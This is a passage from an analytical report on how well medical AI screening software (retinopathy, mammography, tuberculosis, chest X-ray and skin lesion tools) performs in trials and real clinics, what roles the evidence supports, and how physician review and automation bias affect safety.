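These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. In practice, both also vary with how advanced the disease is, how good the pictures are and what reference standard the investigators use. IDx-DR found 87% of cases in the 2018 trial, whereas an almost identical version had earlier found 97% in a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff and partly to a stricter reference standard, which used views of the retina that the software never received. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard alone.

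The least favourable recent results come from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the software on 875 inpatients in 2020 and 2021. It gave a result for only 555 (63%). Staff could not take a full set of pictures of 92 patients, and the software rejected the pictures of 228 more. The 2018 trial had relied on pupil drops and on retaking rejected pictures, but the hospital allowed neither. Hunfeld and colleagues chose these rules to imitate a busy clinic, so the 63% reflects that way of working more than the software's ability to read a good photograph.

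The third of patients without a result differed systematically from the rest. Patients whose pictures the software rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those it could grade. Small pupils, cataracts and existing eye disease all made failure more likely. Staff could not get a full set of pictures for half of the 16 patients with known macular oedema in the left eye. A clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would therefore send home some of the people most in need of an examination.

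Practice helped. A medical student had 47% of patients' pictures rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but the rate rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. Equipment and patients also matter. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026), a press release from the maker of a competing system, describes a study at an Israeli clinic in which one beginner got results for 245 of 256 patients without drops. That clinic used a newer camera, and the company had an interest in publicizing the number.

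When IDx-DR gave a result in Karlsburg, it rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of patients and as less severe in 4.8%. The version used there sorted patients into four grades, and rating a healthy eye as mildly diseased would not lead to a referral under the American cut-off, so 41.0% is not the rate of unnecessary referrals. The ophthalmologists may also have overlooked early changes, since only one of them examined each patient. But this cannot explain all of the disagreement, because ophthalmologists who graded the software's own photographs disagreed with it about as often and in the same direction. The software graded only two patients with severe retinopathy too low. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the software, mainly because of the false positives.

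Larger programmes have had better results with other software. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that a system in Thailand screened 7,651 people at nine primary care sites and detected sight-threatening retinopathy with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of the 2018 trial, because sight-threatening disease is easier to detect than all disease beyond the mild stage.

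### Diseases the software does not look for

An ophthalmologist who checks for retinopathy may also notice other eye problems, which RetinaLyze did not screen for in the Danish study. After the software screening, the study's 183 patients also had an ordinary specialist examination, and 96 of them had at least one other finding. Sixteen had cataracts, 11 had the dry form of macular degeneration (an age-related disease of the central retina) and five had glaucoma. Many of the rest had only vague signs, such as a slightly unusual optic nerve, and a single ophthalmologist made all the judgements.

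Abràmoff and colleagues give a lower estimate for IDx-DR. The software did not flag six people with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and they expected about two of the six, or two in 819 people, to have the disease. They also point out that screening for glaucoma, unlike screening for retinopathy, has no proven benefit, so it is not obvious that the software should look for it. This is a fair defence when the people screened have no symptoms. A screening programme has to be worthwhile for the disease it targets, but it need not test for others as long as patients know that it doesn't.

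The defence fails for a patient who comes in because her sight is blurred. The 2018 trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so it did not measure how accurate IDx-DR is for them. The software could be more sensitive in such patients than assumed in the 50% column, because retinopathy that causes symptoms is often advanced, and the software rarely misses advanced disease. But she wants to know why her sight is blurred, and a correct "negative" for retinopathy does not rule out cataract, glaucoma or macular degeneration. If she takes the result as an all-clear, she may go home with a treatable disease undiagnosed. This is a stronger reason than the net benefit calculation for not using the software in that role, because better accuracy for retinopathy would not remove the problem.

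### Reaching a specialist

Many people who are referred to an eye doctor do not go, but the comparison so far, with referring everyone, has assumed that they all do. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that when the FDA authorized IDx-DR, agency official Malvina Eydelman said about half of people with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year. Without the software, those people would often not be examined at all.

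The ACCESS trial tested software screening with young people at an American diabetes centre. One group had an IDx-DR test during a routine diabetes visit, and the other got a referral to an eye doctor and some education about why the eye examination mattered. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, counting the software's test as one, compared with 22% of the second. Of the 25 people in the first group who needed to see a specialist, 16 (64%) did.

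*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined ACCESS with five other studies from four countries. People with a referral were 1.89 times as likely to attend after screening with AI as under the usual arrangements (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rightly rate this evidence as low certainty. Some of the clinics that introduced AI also began sending text reminders or phoning patients to book appointments, and either could raise attendance on its own. ACCESS compared young people who had just heard that something was wrong with their eyes with others who had heard only that they were due for a check, so the first group had a stronger reason to keep an appointment.

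A trial in Rwanda came closest to isolating one cause. Software graded every participant's photographs, and those needing referral were randomly assigned to hear at once or after three to five days, when a person had also graded the pictures. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. So speed helps, though a human grader in the clinic could also provide it, and almost half of the people who heard at once still did not attend. Another randomized trial appeared in 2026. People who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). A Chinese newspaper article, 北京日报's *人工智能辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), reports that the time from screening to a specialist appointment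 also fell.

Attendance can matter more than accuracy. If ordinary referral gets 22% of 1,000 people with undiagnosed retinopathy to a specialist, as in ACCESS, 220 have their eyes examined. IDx-DR would flag 872 of the 1,000, and if 64% of those attended, 558 would see a specialist, a large gain even though the software misses 128 people. But where half of people with diabetes already see an eye doctor every year, ordinary care would reach 500, and the gain would shrink to 58. If few people followed up, the software would get fewer people to a specialist than ordinary care does. In another American study of IDx-DR that Leigh and colleagues include, only 35.5% of people attended after a referral, and at that rate 310 of the 1,000 would see a specialist. The 35.5% counts only visits to one university's eye institute within 90 days, so the true rate was probably higher.

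The harm from the 128 missed cases also depends on the care each patient would otherwise have received. A patient who never sees an eye doctor is hardly worse off for a false negative, because nobody would have found her disease anyway. But a patient who usually goes every year loses a real chance of treatment if she skips the visit because of a false negative. A clinic could reduce this harm by offering the software first to people who have missed their eye examinations.

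### Passing uncertain cases to a physician

Under deferral, a model decides the cases where its score is clearly high or clearly low and passes those in between to a physician. Most patients then get a decision from the model alone.

In this invented example, the model screens the 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have retinopathy. On its own, it misses 128 cases and makes 837 unnecessary referrals. Suppose it instead defers to a physician the 1,000 people whose scores lie closest to its cut-off, and that this group includes 80 of the missed cases, 400 of the unnecessary referrals, and 520 people the model would have classified correctly, 100 of whom have retinopathy. The physician then reads the photographs of 180 people with retinopathy and 820 without. If she is right about 90% of each group, she misses 18 cases and wrongly refers 82 people. Together with the model's remaining errors, that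 makes 66 misses and 519 unnecessary referrals. Deferral cuts the misses by about half and requires the physician to read a tenth of the photographs.

The result depends on how good she is at borderline cases, which are likely to be hard for her too. On its own, the model would have caught 100 of the 180 deferred patients with the disease, or 56%. If she caught only half of them, total misses would rise to 138, more than with no physician. A hospital should therefore test its readers on the cases the model defers. Their accuracy on an ordinary mix of photographs will probably be higher, which could make the hospital overconfident.

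Deferral also does not help the 48 people whom the model confidently but wrongly clears. It works only if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors, which is not guaranteed. IDx-DR flags pictures that are too poor to grade, a simple kind of deferral based on picture quality rather than doubt about the disease. RetinaLyze has a similar setting, but in the Danish practices it rejected no photographs, while human checkers judged 68 of them (18.6%) too poor to use. Some staff had relied on the software to catch bad pictures and did not check for themselves.

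Somebody also has to be available to take the deferred cases. Karlsburg has an ophthalmologist on site once a week, and a rural practice may have none within reach. A second test can sometimes settle some of these cases without a specialist. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 276 people whose photographs suggested macular oedema. In one group everyone went to a specialist, and 69.1% of the referrals proved unnecessary. In the other, software read an OCT scan of each patient and only those with suspicious scans were referred, which cut the unnecessary share to 24.1%. None of the patients who were not referred had macular oedema. Because the second test used a different kind of image, it could correct mistakes that another look at the same photograph might have repeated.

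## Checking what screening studies have tested

A screening study supports using a model only in the role it tested. The 2018 trial of IDx-DR tested the software in roughly the role it now has, but people often cite other screening studies to support roles the investigators never tested. For example, a hospital might let a model work alone because radiologists found more cancers with its help. The hospital would not know how many of those cancers the radiologists found and the model missed, so it could not know how many would go undetected without the radiologists.

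### Mammograms that a radiologist still reads

Some of the strongest evidence on any screening software comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the program Transpara first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. About 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports, and the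 radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that doctors diagnosed after screening had not detected them, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are tumours that the readers overlooked, and others grew after the mammogram. No programme can avoid them entirely, but a clearly higher rate in one group means its screening is missing more cancers.

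The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025. The other figures are from Gommers and colleagues.

| Outcome in MASAI | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
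| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The investigators decided beforehand to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support narrowly met this standard. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, AI support cuts the rate of later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%. The trial does not establish that, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

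The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so it can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer turn up later. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but had as many interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

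The benefit of finding those extra cancers depends on how many were overdiagnosed, meaning they were real but would never have troubled the patient in her lifetime. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy without benefit, yet she counts as a success in the statistics. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI support found roughly 74 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 63 or so would probably have been found at the next screening round or later, and finding those early may help. Others may have been overdiagnosed, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

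*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, treats the extra cancers as a probable benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That they were invasive is somewhat reassuring, since a tumour that has grown into nearby tissue is more likely to cause harm than one still confined to a milk duct. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can also be small and free of spread. Later screening rounds would be more informative, because if AI support mostly brought diagnoses forward, women screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find in the next round.

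MASAI supports using software to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram and to help them as they read, but it does not support having no radiologist read low-risk mammograms. Only one radiologist read the images for about nine in ten women in the AI group, so a hospital that removed that radiologist would be running an untested programme.

Similar arrangements have done well outside trials. In the Capital Region of Denmark, software has decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with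 AI support and 5.7 without it. Neither study randomized the women, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gain. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also explains that the German programme requires two independent radiologists, so PRAIM only provides evidence about AI that assists them.

### Replacing one of two readers

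In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software served as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the mammogram went to a conference of radiologists even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The investigators could then estimate how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist plus the software would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9% more). The software alone would have found 2% fewer than two radiologists (confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more).

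The last result is the easiest to misuse as evidence that a programme could dispense with both readers. Two radiologists had read every woman's mammogram, and radiologists also discussed the suspicious ones before recalling anyone. The study is good evidence for replacing one reader, but its result for the software alone was calculated without running such a programme.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools results from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which the software assisted single readers. The combined detection rate is 13% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using that figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The same caution applies to any average across studies in which the software had different roles.

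Britain is about to learn more about replacing the second reader. The EDITH trial, which the University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer* announced with nearly 700,000 women, has a registered target of 660,000 at about 30 screening centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, planned for enrolment to run from May 2026 to November 2028. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

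- Two human experts read each mammogram, as now.
- One expert reads it and the software acts as the second reader, looking for cancers she may have missed.
- The software sorts mammograms first, and one expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer while two read those with a high one.

At least one person reads every image in all three, and people settle disagreements. The trial's investigators will judge AI support better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and acceptable on recalls if it causes no more than two extra per 1,000. They will also include women whose mammograms the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, in their clinic day's group. This makes the comparison fairer to the programme as a whole, since a clinic has to deal with those women too.

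The investigators will do the main analysis before they have counted interval cancers, which they will do over three years. If the first results show more detected cancers, it will therefore take longer to learn whether women benefited. The British government's announcement, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, already stated that the technology lets one specialist do safely and efficiently what now takes two, which is the claim EDITH is meant to test.

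Research on older images shows why a trial in working clinics is necessary. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, a press article from Imperial College London, reports that Google's software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women on 115,973 British mammograms from 2015 and 2016, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also picked out a quarter of the interval cancers. But on 9,266 current cases in London, it recalled more women than the human readers did, even after the researchers adjusted the criteria.

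Another weakness of retrospective studies is that they measure what the software would have flagged in old images, which may be more than a screening programme would have found. If the software marks a mammogram from 2015 and the woman turned out to have cancer in 2017, the study counts the mark as a success. In a real programme, a radiologist would have had to agree that the mark deserved attention, and might have dismissed it.

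### Mammograms that nobody reads

In March 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, published a study that tested a much bolder role for AI. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the study covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. It used Transpara, the same product as MASAI. The software classified about two thirds of mammograms as low risk, and the new strategy treated those as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

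Compared with standard double reading, this strategy raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The share of women recalled also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Detection improved with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds a layered picture of the breast from several exposures.

Radiologists found more cancers while reading fewer images under the new strategy, but this does not show that the unread images were free of cancer. The strategy left most mammograms unread and gave radiologists help with the rest. If the help led them to find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 and they missed 0.2 per 1,000 in the unread images, detection would still rise by the reported 1.0 per 1,000. A hospital might find more cancers by keeping the help and having radiologists read every mammogram, though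 this would save much less time.

It is also unlikely that any woman was cleared on the software's result alone. A difference of one cancer per 1,000 among 31,301 women could hardly be as statistically significant as the study reports (p < 0.001) unless both strategies used the same women's mammograms. In that case, radiologists did read the low-risk images as part of the standard strategy. This protected the women and would have revealed any cancer that the radiologists caught and the software missed. Cancers that both missed would appear only later, as interval cancers. Elías-Cabot and colleagues conclude that programmes could use the approach safely, but call for more work on the safety and legal questions. Until someone counts the interval cancers, the call for more work seems better founded than the conclusion about safety.

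*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which Moshina and colleagues ran software on 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the high-risk examinations to radiologists would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A cut that large means no radiologist reads many of the images, because keeping one of the usual two readers for every image saves at most half the reading. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women screened, missing 2.7% of them would mean about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women. Help with reading the remaining images might make up for these, but the women who benefited would not be the ones whose cancers were missed.

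### Tuberculosis software in place of a human reader

Tuberculosis screening is the clearest case of an international body accepting software without a human reader. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes may use software "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage. The recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in populations where tuberculosis screening is already advised. It is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. The WHO kept it in a 2025 guideline.

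The software gives each X-ray a score, and the programme chooses a cut-off. Anyone who scores above it has a further test for the bacteria, usually a molecular test or a culture of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). Nobody should start treatment on the X-ray score alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, stresses that the software is not meant as a stand-alone diagnostic test. A false positive therefore usually leads to a sputum test and some worry. A false negative is more serious, because the person goes home untreated and may infect others.

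WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how the expert group reached its decision. The group reviewed three independent evaluations of three software products, without knowing which brand was which. The evaluators set each product to detect 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. Specificity varied widely between settings for both the software and the readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them. The group also noted that the human readers in these studies may have been better than those in many clinics, where there is no radiologist for the software to replace and general practitioners without special training read the X-rays.

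The experts judged screening and triage separately. Fewer than 5% of people in a screening programme typically have tuberculosis, compared with 10% to 20% of those who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, and screening tends to find the disease at an earlier stage. The ethical stakes differ too. A clinic patient with a cough and a negative result should go on to tests for other diseases, since the software looks only for tuberculosis. A human reader might notice a lung tumour on the same X-ray, but the experts had no data on whether software could tell such conditions apart.

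Later research tested the recommendation where it is most needed, with less encouraging results. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) used data from five community studies in South Africa to compare 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not. To find 90% of cases, they had to lower the software's cut-off to 5 on a scale of 100, although the developer's setting is 50. Specificity at that cut-off was only 44.9%. The WHO's target at the time was above 70%, though it revised its targets later that year. The software was less accurate in people with HIV and in people without symptoms, whom screening is meant to reach.

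Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 2.6% have tuberculosis, as in these community studies. At the 90% setting, the software would flag 234 of the 260 people with the disease and miss 26. It would also flag about 5,370 people without tuberculosis, so only one flagged person in 24 would have it. That is poor for a diagnosis, but the software would spare about 4,370 people a sputum test. Scott and colleagues estimate that testing only the people it flagged would cost $2,207 to $3,745 for each case found and started on treatment, compared with $4,698 for testing everyone, but would find fewer cases. With a fixed budget, a country might still find more cases this way, because it could screen more people. The software also detected almost all those who were probably infectious.

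The WHO has kept its limits on the software as products have changed. In June 2025 it announced that six products had met its standards after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a patient organization's copy of the announcement. The WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15. Children with tuberculosis more commonly have swollen lymph nodes in the chest than the cavities that adults develop, and there is too little evidence that software recognizes the disease in them. The WHO also has not set a universal cut-off score. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 study, points out that accuracy at a fixed score varies between countries, so each programme needs to choose its own cut-off using local patients.

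### Normal chest X-rays, moles and cervical slides

Tuberculosis screening looks for one disease. Software that declares a chest X-ray normal has to rule out many more conditions, including tumours, pneumonia and a collapsed lung. In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. There is a reasonable argument for using software this way. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review, reports that 1% to 20% of images in earlier studies were abnormal. Radiologists therefore spend most of their time on healthy people, which may make them more likely to overlook the few who are ill.

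Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The program cleared an X-ray only at a very high level of confidence. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, whereas the hospitals' radiology reports had identified 72.3%. Because of this high threshold, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 8% of all the X-rays, which limited its usefulness. If it performed equally well in a group where only one X-ray in ten was abnormal, it could clear about a quarter of the X-rays. The study compared the program with a panel of radiologists on images that already had reports, so no patient went without a radiologist's reading. It did not follow patients to see who later became ill.

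Some hospitals have gone further with DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses magnified photographs of moles and other marks. When it rates patients' lesions as harmless, these hospitals have used it to discharge them without a dermatologist looking at the lesions. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service, allowed hospitals to use DERM on patients with suspected skin cancer while they gather further evidence.

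This resembles screening, but a family doctor has already seen something suspicious and asked for an expert's opinion, whereas screening programmes invite well people. If the software misses a melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, the health system has wrongly dismissed a concern that one of its own doctors raised. The evidence is also harder to collect than for tuberculosis, because doctors remove and examine suspicious lesions but have no reason to remove one that everybody thinks is harmless. For most discharged patients, the only evidence that the software was right is a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph or the absence of a later cancer diagnosis.

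Some medical images already went without human review before deep learning. In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that examined slides of cervical cells, as a first reader in cancer screening. It could set aside up to a quarter of slides as needing no human review. It mostly replaced laboratory staff rather than physicians, since trained staff normally read the slides first and pass the abnormal ones to a pathologist. The slides AutoPap set aside therefore had no human reader who could refer them to a physician.

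In an English trial called MAVARIC, Kitchener and colleagues (2011) compared manual slide reading with reading guided by either of two automated systems, one of them a successor to AutoPap. Reading with automated guidance found about 8% fewer cases of serious precancerous change. The slides that the machine set aside unread rarely contained disease, so much of the loss seems to have come from slides that people read with a machine's guidance. Letting a machine cautiously rule out some slides on its own can therefore be safer than having it guide human readers, and if a trial reports only the combined result, readers may misjudge which part of the system is at fault.

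### Why missed cases stay hidden

If a model wrongly flags a healthy person, the follow-up examination usually reveals the mistake, but a person it wrongly clears gets no follow-up. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes how a missed breast cancer eventually surfaces, either as an interval cancer or at a later stage in the next screening round. That can take years, and by then the patient may have moved or changed hospitals. Even if the first hospital hears of the diagnosis, someone must retrieve the old image and judge whether the disease was already visible.

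Serious misses are so rare that checking a small sample of cleared images is nearly useless. Suppose one cleared mammogram in 1,000 contains a visible cancer. A hospital that clears 100,000 mammograms a year would miss 100 cancers. If a radiologist read 500 of those mammograms at random, there would be a 61% chance that none contained a cancer, and the result could falsely reassure the hospital. It would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including even one cancer, and the radiologist might overlook it.

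Before leaving any images unread, a hospital can run the software silently while radiologists continue to read everything, then examine each case in which the software would have cleared an image that a radiologist flagged. This covers all patients instead of a sample, but it cannot find cases that both the software and the radiologists missed. To find those, the programme has to match its records with a cancer registry or a similar database, as EDITH plans to do. Some conditions, such as pneumonia, have no such registry, so a hospital may learn that it missed a case only if the patient returns to the same emergency department.

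### Agreement with radiologists and patient outcomes

Many studies treat radiologists' opinions as the correct answers. This is convenient because the opinions already exist, but it can make the model's score misleading. If the radiologists and the model miss the same tumour, the study counts the patient as healthy and the model as correct. If only the model finds the tumour, the study counts a false positive, which lowers the model's score.

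In MASAI, standard reading by two radiologists had a sensitivity of 73.8%, so they missed about a quarter of the cancers that came to light within the follow-up period. Software that agreed with them perfectly would have missed the same cancers. Agreement is still worth measuring when a model would replace a radiologist, because a model that reached the same conclusion in every case would do no additional harm, whatever its accuracy. But studies never find perfect agreement, and they need other evidence to determine which was right when the model and the radiologist differed.

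A laboratory test or a biopsy provides some of that evidence, so the tuberculosis studies are stronger on this point than the Danish chest X-ray study. Following patients is better because it picks up disease that nobody suspected at the time. Even interval cancers are only a proxy for whether women live longer or need less severe treatment, which is what they care about. A programme can find more tumours without preventing more deaths, as happened with the mass chest X-rays that Wilson and Jungner discussed. Measuring the effect on deaths would take many years, and the software would be out of date by then, so it is reasonable to act on interval cancers as long as somebody keeps counting deaths.

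The table compares the role that each study tested with the role that its investigators or others have claimed for the software.

| Study or policy | Role tested | Role claimed | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Choosing between one and two radiologists, and helping them read | The same | Supports the claim, though the extent of overdiagnosis is unknown |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Acting as a third reader beside two radiologists | Replacing one radiologist, or both | Supports replacing one; the result for the software alone is a calculation |
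| EDITH | Replacing the second reader, or choosing between one and two | One specialist can safely do the work of two | Main results due after enrolment ends, and interval cancers later still |
| Córdoba study | Clearing low-risk mammograms, and helping two radiologists with the rest | Low-risk mammograms can safely go unread | More cancers found overall, but safety depends on interval cancers |
| WHO tuberculosis policy | Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis before a sputum test | Replacing human readers for people aged 15 and over | Supports the claim for tuberculosis only, less well for people with HIV or no symptoms |
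| Danish chest X-ray study | Sorting X-rays that already had reports | Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist | Shows agreement with a panel of radiologists, not what happened to patients |

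## Testing whether physician review makes patients safer

Many domain limits are based on the assumption that a physician who sees a model's output will catch its errors. Testing this requires results for the model alone, the physician alone, and the physician with the model's output. Most studies leave out at least one of these. The MASAI trial, for example, had no group in which the software worked alone. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, finds that most studies test algorithms in isolation instead of examining how radiologists work with them.

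### The model, the physician and the two together

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that covers all three arrangements. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Some X-rays came with a model's estimate of how likely each condition was, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the investigators judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

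The model scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal statistical combination of the model's estimates and the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88. But on average, the radiologists were no more accurate with the model's output than without it. They did take the output into account, and the gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18.3%. It made them more accurate when the model gave a condition a very low probability and less accurate when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

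When the model ruled out a condition with high confidence, it was also more accurate alone than radiologists who had its output. Unaided radiologists were more accurate than the model when its confidence was low. Physician review therefore improved some results and worsened others.

Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in 2023 and used a model from 2019. Newer models may well be more accurate, but radiologists would still have to work out when to rely on them.

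Physicians have had similar trouble with large language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases, and the relevant facts had already been collected. Collecting them is much of a physician's work with a real patient.

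Later results are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also suggests that physicians may benefit more with training or if the model fits into a collaborative workflow.

Assistance has worked best in tasks such as colonoscopy, where a physician (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. Software marks possible growths on the live video, and the endoscopist can check each one by looking. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez also reviews, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that assistance helps when the physician can check the output easily, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes about as much thought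 as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested. Colonoscopy trials also have no software-only group, because the software cannot steer the camera, so they don't show how well endoscopists correct its mistakes.

### How reviewers go wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias dates from before 2024. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the investigators had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. According to Sánchez, the radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

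| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, because software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and because the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. But rarer errors could make reviewers less watchful.

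Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong suggestion, but when software misses a cancer, it marks nothing, and the reviewer has to find the cancer without a prompt. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but its result matters for any programme that relies on physicians to catch what a model misses.

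Wrong advice misleads other physicians too. Hanhart and Zohar's *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their baseline, while a standard model raised it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Physicians may also be no more gullible with machines than with people, since in one experiment the same wrong advice did about as much harm when investigators attributed it to a human expert.

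A related problem is anchoring, where a physician who sees a conclusion first may interpret everything else in light of it, even if she doesn't mean to defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms on their own and then reconsidered them with AI. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of assistance. But when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so a model's agreement can make a physician more confident without giving her a better reason to be.

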